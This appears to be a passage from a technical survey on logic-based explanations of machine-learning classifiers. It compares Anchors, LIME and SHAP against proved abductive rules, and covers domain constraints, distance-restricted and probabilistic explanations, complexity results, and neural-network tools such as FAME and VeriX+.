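Anchors is only meant to find rules with high precision under a distribution, so these results don't show that it fails. The validation test is stricter because it can reject a rule over a counterexample whose combination of feature values could never occur.

Ribeiro and colleagues had tested their rules on real inputs that they had set aside. For models with 400 boosted trees, the rules were right about 96.2% of the inputs they applied to in the income data, 94.8% in the data on released prisoners and 99.3% in the Lending Club data. The 2019 models were smaller, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but they are compatible. Nearly every rule about the prisoners can have a counterexample somewhere even if such rules are right, on average, about 95 of every 100 real people they cover. That accuracy is enough for someone who wants a rough idea of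 how the model treats ordinary cases, but not for a person who has been told that their features guarantee the decision.

### Counting the counterexamples

Validation rejects a rule whether it has one counterexample or a million. To distinguish such rules, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), used the classifier's formula to measure each rule's precision. Model counting means counting the solutions of a formula, which logicians call its "models". If all inputs have equal weight, precision is the ratio of two such counts. For the pit viper's rule, the counts are 3 and 32, which can be found by hand. For larger classifiers, exact counting is impractical even by computer, so the researchers used a program that estimates the number. It adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions,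 until few enough are left to count. If 37 solutions are left after ten constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2^10 = 37,888.

They applied this to small neural networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, which makes them easy to write as logical formulas. The networks used three of the datasets from the other 2019 study, and they used Anchors to explain 300 randomly chosen decisions for each. Anchors estimated the average precision of its rules at over 0.99. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 for Lending Club, 0.25 for the released prisoners and 0.34 for the income data. The rules for the income data were therefore right, on average, for only about 65% of the combinations they covered.

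Many of those combinations differ greatly from the person whose decision the rule explains, so the researchers repeated the count with only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. The gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20. Anchors is meant to describe the model's behaviour near one input, so a gap of 0.2 in that neighbourhood is harder to excuse than the larger gap over the whole feature space. The second count still weights realistic and unrealistic combinations in the neighbourhood equally.

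The precision estimates are uncertain. Each is a ratio of two counts, and the program guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with 80% confidence. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%. With errors of that size, the gaps for the income and prisoner data would remain large.

### Later tests

The 2019 comparison covered one kind of model and five datasets. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended it to 62 datasets, made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into ranges in different ways. They tested boosted trees, neural networks with weights of 1 or −1, and decision lists, which are chains of "if, else if" rules. They also added SHAP, and turned the weights from SHAP and LIME into rules by keeping every feature whose weight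 supported the decision.

Each rule was validated twice, first over all combinations of feature values and then without combinations, such as an unmarried husband, that contradict patterns in the data. The table gives the share of rules that were sound.

| Method | Combinations checked | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | all | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| Anchors | plausible only | 74% | 73% | 70% |
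| LIME | all | 6% | 38% | 8% |
| LIME | plausible only | 31% | 61% | 48% |
| SHAP | all | 49% | 73% | 59% |
| SHAP | plausible only | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Most of Anchors' failures therefore come from impossible inputs, as its defenders would expect. But more than a quarter of its rules still had a counterexample that fitted the patterns in the data. SHAP may have done better partly because its rules were longer, since longer rules are more likely to be sound and the test did not adjust for length.

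The study also found that computing a proved rule from scratch was faster than sampling one with Anchors. For boosted trees, computing a proved rule took 0.08 seconds on average, while Anchors took 0.35 seconds to produce a rule that was probably unsound. For the neural networks, the times were 0.2 and 11.4 seconds. The models were small, with 25 trees per class or at most 64 neurons in a layer. For models of this size, someone who has the formula gains little by sampling a rule with Anchors and then repairing it.

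People without the formula can still look for contradictions between rules. If two rules predict different classes and some input satisfies both, at least one is wrong about that input, and a single query to the classifier shows which. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, given the high precision of the rules. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the same three datasets, generated a rule for every input in the validation data, and found conflicts for every dataset and every model. Conflicts were often most common for logistic regression, the simplest of the models, and least common for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

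Counterexamples also turn up among ordinary rows of data, without a solver to construct them. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, explained the decisions of random forests on 35 datasets and checked the rules against up to 10,000 rows from each. The rules from Anchors had an average precision of 0.97, in line with what the method is designed to reach. Yet 256 of the 322 rules (80%) also applied to at least one row that the model had put in another class.

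CovAXp builds a rule that has no counterexample in a fixed sample of rows. It compares the input with every row of another class and selects features until each of those rows differs from the input in at least one selected feature. It favours features that distinguish the input from many of those rows and whose values the input shares with rows of its own class. Its rules had 2.5 literals on average and took 0.11 seconds to find, compared with 4.2 literals and 62 seconds for Anchors. However, they covered only 13% of the rows in the input's own class, compared with 26% for Anchors. Like any rule from a fixed sample, they may also fail on an input outside it.

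## Choosing which inputs a rule must hold for

Whether a rule is sound depends on which inputs count as counterexamples. The lender's model approves three of the four applicants with an income and rejects the one with a debt and no guarantor. The rule "income, so approve" is therefore unsound if such a person can apply, but sound if nobody with a debt ever applies without a guarantor. The table shows whether the rule is sound for several choices of inputs.

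| Inputs that count | "Income, so approve" |
|---|---|
| the whole feature space | false, one counterexample |
| inputs in which everyone with a debt has a guarantor | sound |
| inputs that differ in at most one feature from the applicant with an income, no debt and a guarantor | sound |
| all eight inputs, equally likely | 75% precise |
| real applicants, if 1% of those with an income have a debt and no guarantor | 99% precise |

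Rules are still commonly required to hold over the whole feature space. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, from August 2026, defines abductive explanations with this requirement. Applying the definition requires access to the model but no knowledge of who applies. The definition also keeps the explanations of different decisions compatible, because no input can satisfy two sound rules that predict different classes. Cooper and Amgoud call this property coherence. Rules checked only against a sample can lack it, as the two contradictory lender rules in the first section do.

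### Ruling out impossible inputs

A domain constraint is a condition that every possible input meets, such as "anyone who is pregnant is a woman". Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. "Drug A and not drug B" is then a needlessly long pre-condition, since "drug A" covers the same patients. With constraints, a set X of features is sufficient for the class c of an input v if

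for every input x: if x meets the constraints and has the same values as v on X, then f(x) = c

The solver still searches for a counterexample, but now only among inputs that meet the constraints. Removing inputs can't create a counterexample, so every sound rule stays sound, and some of its literals may become unnecessary. Gorji and Rubin proved that every abductive explanation contains one that takes the constraints into account and is at least as short. This result holds because they leave the classifier undefined on impossible inputs. If they treated those inputs as rejections instead, every rule for approval would need extra literals to exclude them.

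Some constraints come from how people encode data. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict how patients recover from head injuries, and encoded seven age groups as seven yes-or-no features. The full feature space then includes patients who belong to several age groups at once. For one patient in group 1, the explanation over that space had four literals: not in group 6, not in group 7, and one each for motor response and pupils. If every patient must belong to exactly one group, "group 1" can replace the first two literals. The new rule is shorter but covers one age group instead of five. Gorji and Rubin report both rules and offer no way to choose between them.

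For 5,440 inputs, no explanation had fewer than three literals. The shortest explanation had five literals for 44% of these inputs without constraints and for 7% with them.

Constraints can also make a rule puzzling. Another of their classifiers takes a finished game of noughts and crosses and predicts whether X has won. Given the rules of the game, one sound explanation is that O has a corner and the three squares next to that corner, including the centre, are empty. This explanation doesn't mention any crosses. Every line through that corner includes an empty square, so O could only have won with three noughts elsewhere. That would make four noughts and at least four crosses, but only six squares can be full. A draw would have filled the board, so X must have won. The explanation is correct, but the reasoning behind it has much more to do with the game than with the classifier.

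### Superfluous explanations

The same thing happens with the lender. Suppose everyone with a debt has a guarantor, which leaves six possible applicants. The model rejects only the one with no income, no debt and no guarantor. For the approved applicant with an income, a debt and a guarantor, the only abductive explanation over the whole feature space is "guarantor". With the constraint, "income" and "debt" are each sufficient as well. The rule "if debt, approve" holds for every possible applicant, but only because everyone with a debt has a guarantor, so an applicant who took it as advice would be misled.

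To discard such explanations, Cooper and Amgoud drop a sound rule if another sound rule for the same decision covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. "Debt" covers two possible applicants, and "guarantor" covers both of them and two others, so they drop "debt". They keep "income" because it covers an applicant without a guarantor.

The reduction can be large. In one of their examples, a classifier uses only its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least k of the others are true. If there are ten others, all true, and k is five, any five of them are enough to guarantee the decision. The decision then has 252 superfluous explanations and one that names the feature the classifier uses.

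This comparison takes a lot of computation. To show that a rule survives it, one has to show that every rule with greater coverage fails on some possible input. Cooper and Amgoud proved that the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of "for every, there is" questions that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP and coNP. Merely adding constraints to the solver's formula takes much less computation. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the average time for an abductive explanation of a small neural network from 196 to 152 milliseconds and hardly changed the time for boosted trees.

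### Constraints learned from data

Yu and colleagues extract the constraints from the training data, and they used them to separate plausible from implausible counterexamples in the tests described in the previous section. Their program removes the class column and then, for each feature, looks for short rules that predict its value from the other features without exception. In a table of people's incomes, for example, it finds the rule "if husband, then married". It found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average and finished within 30 seconds on 59 of the 62 datasets.

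The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Abductive, no constraints | Abductive, with constraints | Contrastive, no constraints | Contrastive, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending Club | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| released prisoners | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

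Contrastive explanations get longer when only possible inputs count, because some of the changes they rely on are impossible. Over the whole feature space, the lender's applicant with an income, a debt and a guarantor could lose approval by losing only the guarantor. But if everyone with a debt must have a guarantor, that change produces an applicant who can't exist. The only possible rejected applicant then differs in all three features, so the contrastive explanation contains all three.

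A false constraint can make a rule unsound. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a small model that predicts a high income for anyone who is married, and otherwise a low income for any man who is not a husband. Its prediction for a separated man who lives outside a family has the explanation "if male, not in a family and separated, then low income". A handful of rows can yield the constraint "if male and not in a family, then separated", which shortens the rule to "if male and not in a family, then low income". A married man who lives apart from his family is a counterexample to the shortened rule, since the model predicts a high income for him. A man who has never married also breaks the constraint, but the rule still holds for him because the model predicts a low income.

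On data that Yu and colleagues had set aside, the average extracted constraint held for about 99% of inputs. But an input must meet every constraint to count. If each of 2,000 constraints fails for 1% of new inputs, the average new input breaks 20 of them. These failures may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs, but a proof guarantees nothing about an input that breaks even one constraint it relies on.

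To let users judge the constraints, Yu and colleagues list the ones that an explanation depends on. Their program removes constraints one at a time and keeps only those the solver needs to prove the rule. A user who sees "male and not in a family, so separated" on the list can reject the explanation. A constraint can also be included in the rule. For example, "income, and either no debt or a guarantor, so approve" is sound over the whole feature space, and it states the assumption that "income, so approve" leaves out.

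### Staying close to one input

Another option is to count only inputs near the one whose decision needs explaining. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a distance-restricted explanation as a smallest set X of features (none can be dropped) for which

for every input x: if x has the same values as v on X, and d(x, v) ≤ ε, then f(x) = c

Here d is a distance and ε is a limit that the user chooses. In their example, a classifier with three numerical features outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1. Over the whole feature space, the explanation must include all three features, because either x₂ or x₃ alone could grow until x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4.

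Now let the distance be the sum of the changes to the three features, with a limit of 1. If x₁ stays at 1, then x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 3, so x₁ alone is sufficient. The same arithmetic gives the explanation for any other limit.

| Limit ε | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | x₁ |
| above 2 | x₁, x₂ and x₃ |

The first row is empty because no change that small can alter the class. An input within distance ε that gets a different class is an adversarial example. The best-known ones are images that a classifier gets wrong after changes too small for people to notice. A distance-restricted abductive explanation therefore consists of features that, if fixed, leave no adversarial example within distance ε. The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*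 (2023) shows that when distance is the number of changed features, an adversarial example that changes k features amounts to a set of k features whose change can alter the decision.

Because of this link, the deletion algorithm can replace its solver for the whole feature space with an existing fast tool that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The algorithm calls the tool once per feature, and the tool must be able to hold chosen features fixed. Marques-Silva describes this as giving up global validity to make explanations of larger models feasible.

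The model doesn't determine the right limit, though, and the explanation can grow from one feature to three when the limit passes 2. Closeness is also a poor guide to which inputs are possible, because changing one feature of a real applicant can produce an impossible one, and two real applicants may differ in every feature. The terminology is also confusing. *FAME* (2026), which describes a method for neural networks, uses "abductive explanation" for the distance-restricted kind, so readers have to check which inputs a published guarantee covers.

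### Accepting a small share of counterexamples

A probabilistic explanation allows some counterexamples. It is a set X of features for which

P( f(z) = f(v), given that z has the same values as v on X ) ≥ δ

The probability is the rule's precision, and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Anchors estimates the precision from samples, while the methods in this section compute it from the model. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, give a decision tree for which two features are sufficient over the whole feature space. A rule using only one of them covers 16 inputs, of which 15 get the right class, so its precision is 93.75%. With a threshold of 0.93, the explanation therefore needs only that feature.

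Whether a rule passes depends on the distribution of inputs. With a threshold of 0.95, "income" passes for the lender if 1% of applicants with an income have a debt and no guarantor, but fails if all inputs are equally likely. Much of the theory assumes equally likely inputs, which still counts impossible combinations as much as possible ones. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that estimating the true distribution is often infeasible, so researchers commonly use the rows of a dataset instead. With a threshold of 1, using those rows gives the same explanations as the fixed sample described earlier. At that threshold, a distribution that gives every input some weight requires the rule to hold for the whole feature space, and one that gives no weight only to impossible inputs has the same effect as domain constraints.

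When the precision threshold is below 1, a set of features that meets it can fail after another feature is added. In the lender example for Anchors, adding "no guarantor" to "income" lowered the precision from 3/4 to 1/2. This breaks the deletion algorithm, which assumes that if a feature can't be dropped at one step, it can't be dropped later, after other features have been removed.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using three yes-or-no features. The precision figures in the paper's example fit a model that rejects inputs with exactly two of the features and approves all others. The example's input has all three.

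| Features held fixed | Inputs covered | Approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |

With a threshold of 5/8, the algorithm tries to drop each feature in turn, fails every time and returns all three, even though the empty set also meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues call such a result locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped, although several together might be. In their experiments, locally minimal explanations usually had no smaller subset that met the threshold, so losing the guarantee of full minimality seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

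Recovering the guarantee is computationally hard. The deletion algorithm quickly finds an ordinary abductive explanation for a decision tree, but Arenas and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find a minimal probabilistic one in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the hardness result to approximating the size of the smallest one. For arbitrary logical circuits, even checking a single candidate requires counting inputs, and finding the smallest explanation also requires searching among candidates. Arenas and colleagues showed that minimal probabilistic explanations are easy to find for decision trees in which adding a feature can never turn an approval into a rejection.

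Approximate methods often find rules that are close to the best possible precision. The method in *Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees* (Bounia, 2024) starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the feature that raises precision most. In one example, a bank approves an applicant who has a permanent contract, is under 40, earns more than 35K and has repaid a previous loan. The method finds the rule that uses the contract and the repaid loan, which has a precision of 1, whereas the contract and age give only 3/4. Bounia compared the method with exact search on 18 datasets, limiting both to the features on the tree path that led to the decision. The method's average precision was within 0.006 of the best possible for rules of the same maximum length on 16 datasets, and 0.08 and 0.12 below it on the other two. Exact search averaged up to 25 minutes per decision.

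### Inputs with missing values

An input may be incomplete because, for example, a patient has not had every test or an applicant has declined to state an income. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) lets a missing feature take any value and determines which classes remain possible. An explanation is then a smallest set of the known values that guarantees the prediction will be one of those classes. Filling the gap with a guess would make the explanation depend on that guess.

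Their example is a decision tree that grades patients from "dengue probable" to "non-dengue probable" in four steps. For one patient, four blood measurements are known, but the temperature and the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, are missing. Whatever the two missing values are, the tree outputs "dengue likely" or "dengue probable". A doctor who would treat the patient the same way in either case can ask which of the four measurements guarantee one of these two results, and may learn that further tests would not change the treatment.

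A solver finds the possible classes with one query per class, and the deletion algorithm then runs as usual on the known values. Béjar and colleagues proved that explaining a partial input this way is no harder than explaining a complete one, for any family of classifiers, and that the method also works with domain constraints. If the lender doesn't know whether an applicant with a guarantor has a debt, the applicant is still approved and the explanation is still "guarantor". If the lender knows only that the applicant has an income, both decisions remain possible, so there is no decision to explain yet.

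### The dispute over the whole feature space

Izza and colleagues argue that people who make high-risk decisions must be certain that explanations are sound. They write that if the same explanation fits both an approved and a declined loan application, it does not show why the bank declined one of them. They conclude that nobody should use explanations without guarantees, such as those from Anchors, in high-risk settings.

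Critics reply that this certainty makes explanations long by covering inputs that don't matter. Bassan and colleagues report rigidity as a common criticism, since a guarantee over the whole domain can make explanations too large or uninformative. Results from Yu and colleagues support this, with constraints cutting the smallest abductive explanation from 17 features to two in extreme cases. Bounia adds that people can keep only about seven items in mind.

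The two sides overlap a good deal. Izza and colleagues insist on rigour, but in the same paper they developed practical ways to compute probabilistic explanations because sound ones were often too long. Both sides want proofs about the model and disagree mainly about which inputs the proofs should cover.

The critics are right that an impossible counterexample is no reason to doubt a rule, but it is hard to know which inputs are impossible. A mistyped form, for example, can describe a four-year-old with a mortgage. Treating too many inputs as possible makes a rule longer than necessary but still true, while treating too few as possible can make it false for a real person. The false rule will also look like the better explanation because it is shorter.

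### A test for choosing

Which inputs a rule must hold for depends on what people will use it to decide and whether the inputs can shift. If a bank tells applicants that their features guarantee approval, or lets staff apply the rule without running the model, the rule must hold for every input that anyone could submit. Inputs that break a constraint can be safely excluded if the constraint is true by definition, such as membership of exactly one age group, or if software rejects every form that breaks it. A pattern extracted from past data meets neither condition, so it belongs in the rule's pre-condition, where people can see it.

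A precision of 99% on recent applications is enough for a rough picture of ordinary cases, but it may not hold if the mix of applicants changes. If the lender starts advertising to people in debt, the precision of "income, so approve" could fall to 40%, as in the earlier example, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

A distance limit suits questions about small errors, such as whether a decision would stay the same if a blood measurement were slightly wrong. The limit can then be based on the instrument's accuracy. For advice to a refused applicant, domain constraints matter most, because a change that nobody can make is useless however few features it involves.

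## Proving rules for neural networks and what it costs

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the kind of model. A chart in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) sorts models by how hard it is to find one abductive explanation, based on results up to 2022.

| Models | Worst case | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| decision trees, naive Bayes, monotonic classifiers | polynomial time | fast |
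| random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | hard | usually fast |
| neural networks, Bayesian networks | hard | slow |

Rules are easy to prove for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class. As with the lender's guarantor, checking the least favourable input that a rule covers is enough to determine whether the rule is sound. The deletion algorithm therefore needs only one query per feature.

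*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a July 2026 talk, reports no observable improvement since 2019 in computing explanations of neural networks that hold over the whole feature space. Most recent work on networks therefore proves rules only for inputs within some distance of the one being explained.

### Minimal and smallest explanations

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation, which need not be the smallest. Finding the smallest one can be much harder.

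Suppose the lender's model is a decision tree that checks the guarantor, then the income, then the debt. Two of its paths end in rejection. The table compares them with the approved applicant who has an income, no debt and a guarantor.

| Path to "reject" | Features on which the applicant differs |
|---|---|
| no guarantor, no income | guarantor, income |
| no guarantor, income, debt | guarantor, debt |

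A sound rule for this approval has to block both paths, so it must fix at least one feature from each row. A program can verify this by checking each path, which takes little time even for a large tree. The deletion algorithm might return "income and no debt", which is minimal, although "guarantor" alone also blocks both paths. To find the smallest explanation, the program has to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every row. As Bassan and colleagues report, Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is NP-hard for decision trees. The smallest contrastive explanation is easy to find, because it is the row with the fewest features.

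For a linear model with two classes, both are easy. The model adds up a number for each feature and approves if the total is at least zero. Suppose an applicant's total is 6, and changing each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 9. If the first two vary together, the total falls by at most 3 and the applicant is still approved, so the last two features are an explanation. No explanation is smaller, because letting any three features vary could lower the total by 7 or more, which is enough for a rejection.

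Proving rules for neural networks is harder because even checking one rule is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest explanation is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a set of at most k features such that, for every input, …?" Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP and coNP. Later work found similar results for ensembles of decision trees.

| Model | One minimal abductive explanation | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
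|---|---|---|---|
| linear model, two classes | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| tree ensemble or neural network | one coNP-complete check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

A model that people can read can still be hard for a program to analyse. According to *PyXAI* (2026), slides on a software library of the same name, counting the inputs in a class and identifying irrelevant features are NP-hard for decision lists, as they are for neural networks.

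In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's refutation was published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hardness results in the table don't depend on the hypothesis, and they stand because P versus NP remains open. Lower bounds that did depend on it, such as a claim that some explanation problem takes exponential time, lose their support. The refutation alone does not make large proofs practical. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be faster than exponential, but it would still take 2^100 steps for a formula with 10,000 variables. The earlier argument that a black box may need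 2^k queries is also unaffected, since it is about the number of queries, not computing time.

### Explanations that hold on average

In 2024, Bassan and colleagues studied global explanations, which are sets of features that are sufficient for every input. This requirement is so strict that the set often includes nearly every feature. For the lender, it includes all three because each matters to some applicant.

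Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that the problem becomes easier if the set of chosen features only has to work well on average. Each input gives a rule that fixes the chosen features at that input's values. The global score is the precision of these rules, averaged over all inputs.

The earlier classifier that rejects inputs with exactly two of its three features shows the difference. In the table, all eight inputs are equally likely.

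| Features held fixed | Precision for the input with all three features | Average precision over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| any one | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| any two | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

For a single input, fixing another feature can lower the precision, so the deletion algorithm does not guarantee a minimal explanation. The precision averaged over inputs never falls when another feature is fixed, so the algorithm does find a minimal global explanation. Bassan and colleagues proved that it does this in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset supplies the distribution. The smallest global explanation can also be approximated to within a constant factor, whereas no bounded approximation is possible for single decisions.

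These results give an individual applicant no guarantee, because average precision can be high even when precision for that applicant is low. A score computed on a dataset also covers only the combinations of feature values that appear in it.

### Bounds instead of exact solving

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. An exact solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Twenty neurons allow about a million combinations, although a good solver can rule out many of them together.

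To find a distance-restricted explanation of why a network classifies a picture as a "7", current tools let each pixel's brightness change by a small amount, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a standard picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the deletion algorithm then needs 784 robustness checks, one per pixel. It can't simply run them all in parallel, because each check depends on which pixels it has already removed from the explanation.

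VeriX+, a 2024 tool that uses the exact solver Marabou, reduces the number of checks by trying to free half of the remaining pixels at once and splitting a half only if the attempt fails. Its results depend on the order in which it tries the pixels. *FAME* notes that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter.

A faster check computes limits for each neuron's output instead of the exact set of possible outputs. Suppose a neuron's total x can range from −1 to 1. The straight line (x + 1)/2 is never below the neuron's output, so it can serve as an upper limit. At x = 0 the line gives 0.5, although the true output is 0, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

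If no other class can score higher than the predicted class even with these overestimates, the proof is valid for the real network. If another class might score higher, there may be a counterexample, or the limits may be too loose. The program then has to keep the pixel, so its explanations are sound but may contain pixels that an exact solver would drop.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a 2025 paper by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, simplifies the whole network instead. Their method builds a much smaller network, designed so that any explanation proved for it also holds for the original. If the proof fails on the small network, the method enlarges it step by step and tries again, so many checks may never need the full network.

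*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* describes another approach. Its tool, SpEXplAIn, uses Craig interpolation to extract a formula from the proof that an input can't change class. Craig interpolation takes two contradictory statements and produces a formula that follows from one and contradicts the other. Here the formula is a pre-condition that can cover a whole region of inputs, and the user can adjust how strong it is.

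### How FAME frees many pixels at once

FAME, developed by researchers at Airbus, the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University, uses bounds to free whole groups of pixels without choosing an order. Checking each pixel separately isn't enough, because freeing several together can change the result even when freeing any one of them doesn't. Similarly, the lender would still approve the applicant with an income, no debt and a guarantor if they lost either the income or the guarantor, but not if they lost both.

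FAME therefore calculates the combined effect. For a set A of pixels, it computes

Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rival classes i, of bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all pixels j in A)

Here bᵢ is an upper bound on class i's lead over the predicted class when no pixel changes, so it is normally negative. Changing pixel j can add at most cᵢⱼ to it. If Φ(A) is at most 0, no other class can overtake the predicted class, even when all the pixels in A vary together. This applies the method for linear models to linear bounds on the network.

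Finding the largest set A is NP-hard when there are several rival classes, so FAME uses a shortcut. In an example from *FAME*, class 1 is 10 points behind the predicted class and class 2 is 20 points behind.

| Feature | Most it can add for class 1 | Most it can add for class 2 | Larger share of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program frees feature 3 first because it uses the smallest share. Freeing feature 1 as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, which is still safe. Freeing feature 2 too would raise the total for class 1 to 12, more than its gap of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

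The bounds are loose when every pixel may change. FAME tightens them by assuming that at most m pixels change at a time. It then frees at most m pixels, so the proof covers every change it allows. It tries different values of m, keeps the largest group it can free, recomputes the bounds and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time. A user who wants a truly minimal explanation can pass the result to VeriX+.

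### Explanation sizes and times

*FAME* compares the method with VeriX+ on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The sign networks distinguish the ten most common of the 43 signs. Each dataset has one fully connected network with only 20 hidden neurons and one convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters. The networks classify between 86% and 96% of pictures correctly. Brightness could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs.

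The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time on a laptop-class processor. The averages come from 100 pictures per dataset, excluding those whose class no allowed change could alter.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 448 in 0.4 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
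| digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 190 in 0.5 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 243 in 1.0 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 379 in 1.4 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

With repeated rounds, FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times faster on the last. Its explanations were smaller on three of them, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. On the fully connected sign network, a single round gave the smallest explanations of all, and repeating the process made them larger. The paper doesn't explain why. On the convolutional sign network, running VeriX+ after FAME to guarantee minimality added about two minutes and left the average size unchanged.

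The largest network tested, ResNet-2B, has a little over 100,000 parameters and sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. On this network, the exact method consistently ran out of time or memory, even on a server with a powerful graphics processor. One round of FAME freed only about six of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per picture.

The full procedure, which adds a final test of single pixels, freed only 241 pixels on average. That test should not lower the number, so the two averages may come from different sets of pictures. With either average, the explanation fixes more than half of the picture. The network had been trained to resist changes of exactly the size tested, 2/255, and an ordinary network might be harder to explain.

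These results are far from a proved explanation for a deployed language model. Llama 3 8B, the language model that Yu, Liu and Zhang explained by sampling, has about 70,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-2B, and larger models are in wide use. Words also can't be changed slightly in the natural way that a pixel can be made a little brighter. A proof about a text therefore requires a defined set of replacement words, and allowing many replacements at many positions would probably make the bounds very loose.

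### Errors in the explainers

A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has a bug. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe their library for tree-based models as faithful because it computes explanations from the model itself. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (November 2025) and reported many incorrect explanations.

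In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug. PyXAI incorrectly implemented the rule for breaking tied votes in random forests with two classes, so it sometimes reported explanations as proven when they did not hold for the forest. The developers have fixed the bug and consider such cases infrequent.

They attribute the other discrepancies to different definitions. In their example, a forest approves a drug for patients over 5 who are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, Huang and colleagues' definition gives the explanation "age = 25", while PyXAI gives "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under Huang and colleagues' definition, vaccination status is superfluous in PyXAI's second explanation because the exact age is enough. But that explanation also covers an unvaccinated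 60-year-old, and a doctor who reads "over 5" can notice that the forest would approve the drug for children.

This defence is reasonable, since explanations built from exact values and from ranges can both be sound. It is weaker for the contrastive explanations that were wrong. PyXAI's developers reply that these errors disappear if the user supplies the domain theory, which records facts such as "anyone over 30 is also over 5". Without it, the solver can return an impossible patient as a counterexample. A user who omits the domain theory can therefore get a false explanation even when the program is working as designed.

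One remedy is to prove the explainer correct. In 2023, Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle, to verify algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers, and they generated a working program from the proof. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey reports such certification only for these classifiers, which are among the easiest to explain.

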